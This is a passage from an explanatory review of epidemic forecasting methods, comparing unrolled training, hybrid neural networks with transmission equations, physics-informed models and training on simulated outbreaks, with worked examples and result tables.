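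Green and colleagues also trained new networks only on windows from the teacher-forced network's rollouts, a method related to DAgger. On the chaotic series and weather, the new networks often matched or beat the original at predicting the next true value from those windows. On the transformer, they did much worse. Yet scheduled sampling with tags improved full rollouts there, partly because the tagged networks produced windows from which even the other networks could predict more accurately. Training on rollouts can therefore help by keeping the forecast close to familiar inputs, as well as by improving the response to unfamiliar ones.

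For every network in the experiment, including the teacher-forced ones, the researchers kept the version with the lowest rollout error on separate validation data. Miikkulainen and colleagues instead used one-day error to decide when to stop training the Cognizant predictor. Forecasters can use rollout error for that decision without changing the training loss, which makes it an easier remedy than training a network on its own predictions.

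### What longer unrolling has achieved

The largest gains come from Lee and colleagues' battery models. They trained four kinds of network to predict the internal state of a lithium-ion battery one second ahead, then ran them on their own predictions for 300 steps. Two of the four diverged when trained with K = 1. Unrolling ten steps in training (K = 10) was enough to stabilize the 300-step rollouts, and it reduced a third network's error at the final step by 70% compared with K = 1.

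Forecasting is much easier under these conditions than in an epidemic. The training data came from a simulator without measurement noise, and each network received the battery's full internal state along with the electric current that would drive the next step. An epidemic forecaster works from noisy counts, can't observe most infections directly and doesn't know how people will behave next month. Unrolled training can reduce a model's errors, but it can't supply this missing information.

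Li, Cheng and Gu (2026), in *AROpt*, unroll in blocks. Their models predict at least 96 values at once, feed that block back and predict the next. If e₁ is the average squared error of the first block, e₂ that of the second and so on, their loss is

e₁ + sum over k of 0.5^k × [ 0.9 × e₍k+1₎ + 0.1 × |e₍k+1₎ − e₍k₎| ]

The factor 0.5^k halves the weight of each successive block. The last term reflects their assumption that error should grow along a rollout, and that a drop in error from one block to the next is a sign of inconsistency. Training treats the earlier error in that term as fixed, so a block counts in full if its error has grown but for only 80% if its error has fallen. The assumption fits some epidemics poorly, because a sound forecast made before a peak may miss the peak by a lot and the quiet weeks afterwards by very little.

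Li and colleagues tested the method on electricity use, road traffic and weather, but not on epidemics. They trained four related networks to predict 96 steps, then ran each one eight times in succession to cover 768. In eight of 12 comparisons, this rollout had a lower squared error than the same kind of network trained to predict 720 steps directly. For a network called iInformer on electricity data, the error was 0.229 with the rollout and 0.255 with direct prediction. The direct-prediction results came from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

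The new loss also improved direct forecasting. The iInformer network trained with it to predict 720 steps in one pass had an error of 0.203, lower than the rollout's. Li and colleagues rank large direct models trained with their method above small models run repeatedly. But on weather data, the method raised one older network's 96-step error from 0.182 to 0.505.

### Epidemic forecasters trained through a rollout

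Some recent epidemic models calculate their loss after running transmission equations forward for the whole forecast, so training takes account of how an early error affects later days. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge-enhanced Spatio-temporal Epidemic Forecasting*, do this for daily COVID-19 cases in Japan's 47 prefectures. A network estimates future infection and recovery rates, and equations turn them into case counts one day at a time. Training begins with short forecasts and gradually lengthens them. The table compares the root mean squared error with that of three other models:

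| Model | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 125 | 149 | 230 |
| MepoGNN, which also combines a network with equations | 139 | 178 | 251 |
| GraphWaveNet, a graph network without equations | 234 | 315 | 308 |
| DUET, a general time-series network | 276 | 271 | 268 |

The model was the most accurate at every horizon, but its lead over DUET shrank from 55% at three days to 14% at 14 days because its error nearly doubled while DUET's hardly changed. The test data cover only about nine weeks of summer 2021, most of them in Japan's Delta wave. Ruan and colleagues didn't test the model without the gradual lengthening, so the effect of the lengthening is unknown.

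*EPI-SST* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts up to eight weeks ahead. The model updates a transmission multiplier each week and uses it to calculate new infections from earlier ones, and training runs through all eight updates. For COVID-19 hospital admissions four weeks ahead, its continuous ranked probability score was 0.132, against 0.233 for the next best of the three other models that also gave ranges. This score measures the error of a whole predicted distribution, much as the weighted interval score does.

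Its advantage in point forecasts was much smaller during the unusual 2019–20 influenza season. In one training run, its root mean squared error three weeks ahead was 2.8% below that of the best competitor, EpiFNP. Over three runs, its point errors were within 0.5% of the best competing results, but its distribution score was 12% better. EpiFNP trains a separate model for each horizon, so at three weeks an unrolled model and a direct one made about equally accurate point forecasts.

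Chen and colleagues also tested a version that predicted each week's multiplier independently instead of updating the previous one. Its root mean squared error on hospital admissions was 21% higher on average, though the five training runs varied widely. This supports linking the weeks, but testing unrolled training would require a comparison with the same model trained one week ahead and run for eight. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Ruan and colleagues report that comparison. Neither paper includes a persistence baseline, so their results don't show whether the models forecast better than repeating the last observed value.

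### What it costs

Unrolled training is slower than teacher forcing because the computer can't calculate day 9 until it has a prediction for day 8. With teacher forcing, it already has all the true inputs, so it can often process many days at once. Unrolled training also requires storing the intermediate calculations for all K steps to adjust the parameters. Lee and colleagues chose K = 10 to balance stability against computing time and memory.

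For forecasters built on large language models, retraining may be too expensive, or impossible if the developer doesn't release the model's parameters. In *Closing the Loop*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore leave the language model unchanged and train a small additional network to estimate its error at each step and correct the prediction before it goes back into the input. They prove that errors stay bounded if the corrected system shrinks them at every step and the estimates are accurate enough. Estimates that accurate are hard to get in an epidemic, because past forecasts may show that a model usually runs too high but not how large next week's random shock will be.

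Long chains also make training unstable. In the town's one-number model, a small change in w changes the h-day forecast h × w^(h−1) times as much as the one-day forecast. At w = 1.10, this factor is 12 at seven days and 141 at 21 days. One unusual wave can then cause a very large adjustment to the parameters. Lee and colleagues cap the size of each adjustment, a common precaution called gradient clipping. They also add small random errors to the training inputs, so the network trains on imperfect data without a longer rollout.

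The last days can also dominate the loss. If cases grow by a factor of 1.10 a day and the model's factor is 2% too high, the third week accounts for 91% of the squared error over 21 days, and the first week for less than 0.5%. Training would then sacrifice accuracy in the first week for small gains in the third. Using logarithms of the counts reduces the imbalance, because the error then grows only in proportion to the horizon. Li and colleagues' discount reduces it too, but their default of halving the weight at each step wouldn't suit daily steps, because day 21 would have less than a millionth of the weight of day 1. With three weekly blocks, the weights would be a more reasonable 1, ½ and ¼.

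Squared error flattens the forecasts of models trained over a long rollout, just as it flattens those of direct models. In the shock model with a = 0.95, the best 21-day forecasts made on many different dates vary only about a third as much as the counts they predict. *Expectations vs. Realities* (2026) proves that when the future is uncertain in this way, no single-valued forecast can both minimize squared error and vary as much as real outcomes. Switching between recursive and direct forecasting doesn't remove this conflict, because it comes from the score.

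Hospitals that need realistic peaks can instead use paths simulated with random draws, as Brooks and colleagues did for influenza. Each path will usually have a larger squared error than the flat average, so the flat forecast will rank higher on benchmarks that use squared error. Random draws also require a model of the spread of possible outcomes at each step, which training on squared error alone does not provide.

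## Building transmission equations into the forecast

A network that trains on its own rollouts has to learn from data which epidemic paths are plausible. Transmission equations can exclude some implausible paths from the start. In an SIR model, for example, every infection removes someone from the susceptible group, so a wave can't grow forever. Forecasters have combined such equations with neural networks, and the results depend heavily on whether the equations include whatever is changing the epidemic.

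### What running out of susceptible people does to a forecast

A model that multiplies the town's cases by 1.10 every day would predict more new infections than the town has people 42 days after the end of day 7. An SIR model with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 starts with almost the same growth but slows as susceptible people run out. The table assumes that every infection becomes a case and that about 2,000 people have had the disease by day 7.

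| Horizon | Daily cases, constant growth | Daily cases, SIR model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 345 | 320 |
| 14 days | 672 | 555 |
| 21 days | 1,310 | 876 |
| 28 days | 2,550 | 1,200 |
| 35 days | 4,970 | 1,350 |

The equations lower the forecast by only 7% at one week but by more than half at four weeks, and after five weeks the predicted wave starts to decline. This growing effect is the main reason to expect the equations to help most at long horizons. Even with them, the town's forecast would have been too high. The SIR model predicted 320 cases on day 14, but the town reported 210 because growth slowed for a reason that the model leaves out.

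### One step of a hybrid

In a common type of hybrid, a network sets the transmission rate and the equations then use it to project the epidemic forward. The example below uses the SIRS model, in which recovered people lose their immunity at a rate δ and become susceptible again. Suppose that on day 7 the town has 98,000 susceptible, 650 infectious and 1,350 recovered people, with γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01.

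1. The network reads the recent data and outputs a number between 0 and 1, say 0.5.
2. The model converts this to a transmission rate within fixed limits. With limits of 0.1 and 0.5, β = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.
3. The equations give 0.3 × 650 × 0.98 = 191 new infections, 0.2 × 650 = 130 recoveries and 0.01 × 1,350 = 14 losses of immunity.
4. The town now has 97,823 susceptible, 711 infectious and 1,466 recovered people, and the next step starts from these numbers.

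If the network had output 0.25, β would have been 0.2 and the number of infectious people would have fallen to 647. The equations keep the population constant and account for immunity, but the network's output still determines whether the epidemic grows or shrinks. A forecast for next month therefore requires next month's β, just as Google Cloud's hybrid required next month's mobility.

### Combinations that fail, and EpiNode

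In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried four combinations before proposing their own. They illustrate the failures with example curves rather than error scores.

| Combination | Where forecasts were accurate | Where they failed |
|---|---|---|
| A network that learns how fast each group changes, without epidemic equations | Nowhere beyond the training period | A simulated SIR epidemic, even with all three groups observed |
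| A similar network trained to run both forwards and backwards in time | Nowhere beyond the training period | The same kind of SIR epidemic |
| A physics-informed network, whose loss includes a penalty for violating the equations | Simulated SIR epidemics, and SIRS epidemics with all groups observed | SIRS epidemics with only infections observed |
| Fixed SIRS equations with rates from a network | A simulated SIRS epidemic with only infections observed | Several seasons of real influenza-like illness |

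Both failures with epidemic equations occur because infection counts alone can't distinguish a fall in transmission from a rise in immunity. Several sets of rates can therefore fit the past counts equally well but produce different forecasts.

Their remedy, EpiNode, gives the network more guidance about timing. It splits the infection series into a slow trend, a repeating seasonal part and a remainder. Beyond the forecast origin, it extends the trend as a straight line, repeats the last seasonal cycle and holds the remainder at its past average. Three small networks process these parts, another combines their output into values of β, γ and δ within fixed limits, and the SIRS equations do the rest. (After each step, EpiNode also mixes in 10% of the previous state. The epidemic then moves only 90% as far as the equations imply, so the fitted rates must be about 11% higher to produce the same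 curve.)

Su and colleagues tested EpiNode on four simulated datasets and on influenza-like illness in one US region. The table shows the root mean squared error of selected models on two of these five datasets. EINN is an older network that uses epidemic equations in training, and KAN-ODE is a network that learns rates of change without those equations.

| Model | Simulated SIRS with changing rates | Influenza-like illness |
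|---|---|---|
| EpiNode | 0.0195 | 0.0093 |
| EINN with SIRS equations | 0.0247 | 0.0302 |
| KAN-ODE | 0.0564 | 0.0209 |
| LSTM | 0.1310 | 0.0224 |
| ARIMA | 0.8179 | 0.0216 |

EpiNode's error was 21 to 63% lower than the next best model's across the five datasets. On the influenza data, it placed the peak in the right week on average, while several other models placed it 28 weeks late. The forecast covered the last 30% of a three-year series, or about 47 weeks from one forecast origin. Su and colleagues plot accuracy against lookback window and horizon and describe the long rollouts as stable, but their numerical scores pool the whole forecast period, so the scores don't show how fast error grows.

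The comparison lacks a forecast that repeats last year's season. EpiNode receives a version of that forecast as an input, so some of its advantage on influenza may come from the repeated cycle rather than the equations. Su and colleagues also tuned several of EpiNode's settings for each dataset but report that the competing models used default settings. In two other regions, where the peaks varied more from year to year, EpiNode underestimated the peak.

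A model can also produce an accurate curve from inaccurate rates. On simulated data with changing rates, where guessing would get the direction of change right about 50% of the time, EpiNode was right 67% of the time for β, but only 51% for the recovery rate and 41% for the loss of immunity.

### A renewal equation with room for corrections

EPI-SST, the eight-week forecaster that Chen and colleagues trained through its own rollout, uses a renewal equation instead of compartments. This equation calculates new infections from those of the past six weeks:

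i(h) = R(h) × [ g₁ × i(h−1) + … + g₆ × i(h−6) ]

Here i(h) is infections in week h, and R(h) is a multiplier similar to the reproduction number. The weights g₁ to g₆ are 0.19, 0.23, 0.21, 0.17, 0.13 and 0.09, and are the same for every disease. If infections have been steady at 100 a week and R is 1.2, there will be 120 infections next week. If R then rises to 1.3, the weighted average of the past six weeks is about 104, and there will be about 135 infections the week after. A second weighted average, which allows for delays, converts infections to reported counts.

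The network updates R each week by multiplying it by e^Δ, where Δ must lie between −0.7 and 0.7 and R between 0.1 and 4. These limits are loose, since R can double or halve in a single week. The equation also doesn't subtract infected people from the susceptible population, so a wave ends only if the network lowers R. The equation mainly smooths the infection curve, because each week's infections depend on those of several earlier weeks.

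Chen and colleagues compared EPI-SST with nine other models on four datasets. They averaged the point errors over weeks two to eight. The distribution scores (continuous ranked probability scores) are for week six and cover only the three competing models that gave ranges.

| Dataset | Point error, EPI-SST | Point error, best other | Distribution score, EPI-SST | Distribution score, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
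| COVID-19 hospital admissions | 0.345 | 0.402 | 0.177 | 0.261 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.334 | 0.337 | 0.145 | 0.158 |
| Measles | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| Mumps | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.035 | 0.049 |

EPI-SST performed best throughout, but for COVID-19 deaths and mumps its advantage in point error was only about 1%, less than the variation between training runs. Its predicted ranges were better by a wider margin. A separate part of the network sets the width of those ranges, so the renewal equation probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

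To isolate the equation's effect, the researchers replaced it with an unconstrained neural rollout and measured error on hospital admissions. The average error rose by 32%, from 0.332 to 0.437, but the five runs without the equation had a standard deviation of 0.184. Removing a penalty that controls the width of the ranges raised the error more, by 44%. The researchers also reversed the order of the predicted R values in the trained model. This worsened the distribution score by 14%, which shows that the forecasts depend on the path of R.

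The network can also depart from the equation by adjusting each week's infections by up to about 35% and then shifting the final forecast by up to 0.3 in either direction. On measles and mumps, 0.3 is more than three times the model's typical error, so this second correction is large enough to override the equation there. Halving the limits on both corrections doubled the error on hospital admissions, but removing either correction completely did much less harm, so unstable training may explain part of the doubling.

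### When the equations leave out the cause

The London forecasts in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* show how badly equations can mislead. The two models used the same equations, which divide the population into 16 age groups and track people as susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, recovered or dead. Every week, each model used the data so far to estimate R₀ and the delay in reporting deaths, then forecast deaths one to four weeks ahead.

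The mechanistic model runs many random simulations and keeps those that best match the data. For the other model, the researchers trained a physics-informed network once to approximate the equations' solution for any R₀ from 1.3 to 3, then searched each week for the values that fitted best. Neither model used data on restrictions or mobility.

Both models were tested on simulated epidemics that followed the same equations and on weekly deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave. The table gives the mean absolute error divided by that of a persistence forecast, so values below 1 mean the model beat persistence.

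| Horizon | Simulated (R₀ = 1.5), mechanistic | Simulated (R₀ = 1.5), network | London, mechanistic | London, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.38 | 0.48 | 2.03 | 2.12 |
| 2 weeks | 0.26 | 0.27 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| 3 weeks | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4.03 | 2.64 |
| 4 weeks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 4.34 | 2.85 |

When the equations were right, both models gained skill as the horizon lengthened. In London, both did worse than persistence at one week and fell further behind at four. The network was about as accurate as the mechanistic model at one week, and its errors were 34 to 44% lower at three and four weeks across several measures. But this comparison uses 18 forecasts at one week and 15 at four, all from a single wave and with heavily overlapping data, so it is weak evidence that physics-informed networks are better in general.

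Both models forecast far too many deaths while deaths were rising and around the peak. Their forecasts were about twice the actual number at one week and four to seven times at three and four weeks. London went into lockdown in late March 2020, but the equations don't account for it. With R₀ at least 1.3, infections in the models can decline only once about 23% of people are no longer susceptible. By July, the network's estimates were 1.64 for R₀ and 0.74 for the current reproduction number. If we ignore differences between age groups, those estimates imply that 55% of Londoners had been infected. The lockdown is a much more plausible reason for the decline.

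The 90% intervals contained 50% of outcomes at one week for both models. At four weeks, they contained 33% for the network and 40% for the mechanistic model. The researchers attribute this low coverage mainly to forecasts centred on the wrong level, since many of the intervals were already wide. In the simulated epidemics, by contrast, the network's intervals were too narrow because they reflected only uncertainty about the fitted values, not chance in the epidemic.

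Using only the last five weeks of data raised the overall coverage of the network's 90% prediction intervals in London from 39% to 62% and reduced its errors by 5 to 16%. The mechanistic model's results hardly changed. The researchers also stopped giving extra weight to recent weeks in this test, so the shorter window may not explain the whole improvement.

Transmission equations can work better if the transmission rate can change. *Physics-informed deep learning for infectious disease forecasting* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which a second network estimates a changing transmission rate along with mobility and vaccine doses. In forecasts of COVID-19 in California one to four weeks ahead, the model beat a naive baseline, LSTMs and transformers, and did about as well as a more complicated mechanistic and statistical model. The test covered one state, and it was probably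 easier than live forecasting because the researchers left out the end of the series, where a third wave was still incomplete.

Other results suggest that epidemic knowledge often adds little to a general network or even makes it worse. EINN did better than the LSTM on three of Su and colleagues' four simulated datasets but worse than both the LSTM and ARIMA on real influenza data. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, EINN's point error was within 4% of the LSTM's on all four datasets. Lyu and colleagues also found that adding epidemic priors to general networks often made the forecasts worse.

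### Forecasting six months ahead

The longest forecasts with transmission equations are in Yang and Shaman's *Development of Accurate Long-lead COVID-19 Forecast* (2023), which predicts weekly cases and deaths in ten US states up to 26 weeks ahead. The forecasts start from successive weeks between July 2020 and September 2022. Their system runs 500 versions of a compartmental model, each with slightly different values, and adjusts them every week to match the reported data, without using a neural network. Yang and Shaman tested three ways to improve the long-range forecasts.

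Their first change limits how far the 500 versions drift apart. A version that starts with slightly too much transmission may predict a huge early wave, use up its susceptible people and then rule out the wave that really comes later. At each step of the forecast, Yang and Shaman therefore pull every version towards the average:

new value = average + 0.9 × (old value − average)

If three versions have 400, 500 and 900 infectious people, the average is 600, and moving each count 10% of the way toward it gives 420, 510 and 870. The numbers of susceptible and exposed people are adjusted the same way, but parameters such as the transmission rate stay unchanged. After ten steps, an initial difference shrinks to 35% of its size, unless the epidemic enlarges it again in the meantime.

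To allow for new variants without predicting any particular one, the modelers slightly raise susceptibility and transmissibility at times when a new variant seems more likely. These times are after a large local wave and during the winter and summer periods when much of the world may be having a large wave. For seasonality, they use a model developed for influenza to estimate how local temperature and humidity affect transmission, but let the timing and shape of the season differ from influenza's.

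The table shows the relative gain from each change. A forecast counts as accurate if it is within 25% of the actual count or within a week of the actual peak. The probability column shows how much more probability the forecasts gave to values near the outcome.

| Change | Probability, deaths | Accurate forecasts, cases | Accurate forecasts, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the spread by 0.9 | 13–17% | 33–63% | 24–40% |
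| New-variant rules | 3–8% | 23–28% | 22–25% |
| Adjusted seasonality | 14% | 26% | 18% |

Shrinking the spread raised the probability for cases by 34 to 43%, and the variant rules raised it by 17 to 34%. The variant rules made almost no difference in the winter of 2020–21, before the major variants, and helped most during the Delta wave. Adding seasonality improved forecasts for the winter half of the year but made them worse for the summer half, when several variants began to spread.

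With all three changes, the share of accurate forecasts rose at every range:

| Weeks ahead | Cases, original model | Cases, all changes | Deaths, original model | Deaths, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 26% | 38% | 39% | 48% |
| 9–16 | 4% | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 17–26 | 1% | 16% | 1% | 16% |

The improved model's relative gains are largest at long range, but it still missed by more than 25% in 84% of its forecasts 17 to 26 weeks ahead. It did much better than the best ARIMA-type model that Yang and Shaman tried, but they report no comparison with a persistence forecast.

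All these percentages are probably higher than live forecasts would achieve. The retrospective forecasts used the actual mobility and vaccination data from the forecast period, along with later estimates of how many infections were detected and how many were fatal. Yang and Shaman also based the variant rules on waves they then used in the test, and chose the seasonal settings that performed best. The original model had the same future data, so the comparison between the two versions is more reliable than the percentages.

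They also made one set of real-time forecasts, in October 2022. Six months later, total cases and deaths fell inside the 95% intervals in all ten states, but the weekly death forecasts were too low in five. A test on one winter isn't enough to establish that the intervals are reliable.

Shrinking the spread makes the forecast more confident without adding information. Yang and Shaman found that the 500 versions could become so similar that none contained the true outcome, most often for the week of the peak. The forecast then gave zero probability to what happened, which their logarithmic score penalizes heavily. For this reason, they didn't test factors below 0.9. Even if the average forecast has improved, the narrow range could mislead a hospital using such a forecast to prepare for an unusually early or large wave.

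### Training on simulated outbreaks

Forecasters can also use epidemic theory to generate training data instead of building equations into the forecasting network. This could help early in a pandemic, when there is almost no past data on the new disease. Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Synthetic and Genetic Data to Improve Epidemic Forecasting*, tested the idea on weekly COVID-19 cases in US states from June 2020 to December 2022, using no COVID-19 data for training.

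Their simulator follows individual people and an evolving virus, so new variants can cause new waves. They ran it with a wide range of settings and made 20 imperfect copies of each run, with changes such as added noise and outliers. This produced about 36,600 series of total cases and a similar number for individual variants. They also collected 2,167 real series for other respiratory diseases from before 2020. A small transformer took the last 20 weeks as input and forecast the next four weeks directly.

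The researchers trained four versions of the network on different data and ran each in two ways. One used a state's total cases. The other estimated each variant's cases from its share of sequenced virus samples, forecast each variant separately, and added up the forecasts. All eight combinations beat persistence, with mean absolute errors 7 to 22% lower and weighted interval scores 23 to 37% lower. The best combination used all the training data and separate variants. Around the peak of the first Omicron wave in New Mexico, forecasts from total cases were flat or fell slightly, while forecasts from separate variants correctly showed a steep decline.

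Networks trained only on simulated outbreaks generally did better than those trained only on real ones, and networks trained on both did better still. Osthus and colleagues tested whether the larger amount of simulated data explained this. When the training sets were the same size, performance still differed by source, and it levelled off after about one million examples. The variety of the simulated outbreaks may therefore matter as well as their number.

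These forecasts also had advantages that a live forecaster would lack. The researchers used case counts as they stood in September 2023 and ignored the delay before laboratories publish virus sequences. They also used variant labels from 2023, when experts already knew which variants had mattered. Simulated training data didn't prevent overconfidence at longer horizons. The forecast intervals' coverage was close to the stated level one week ahead but fell increasingly short of it by week four.
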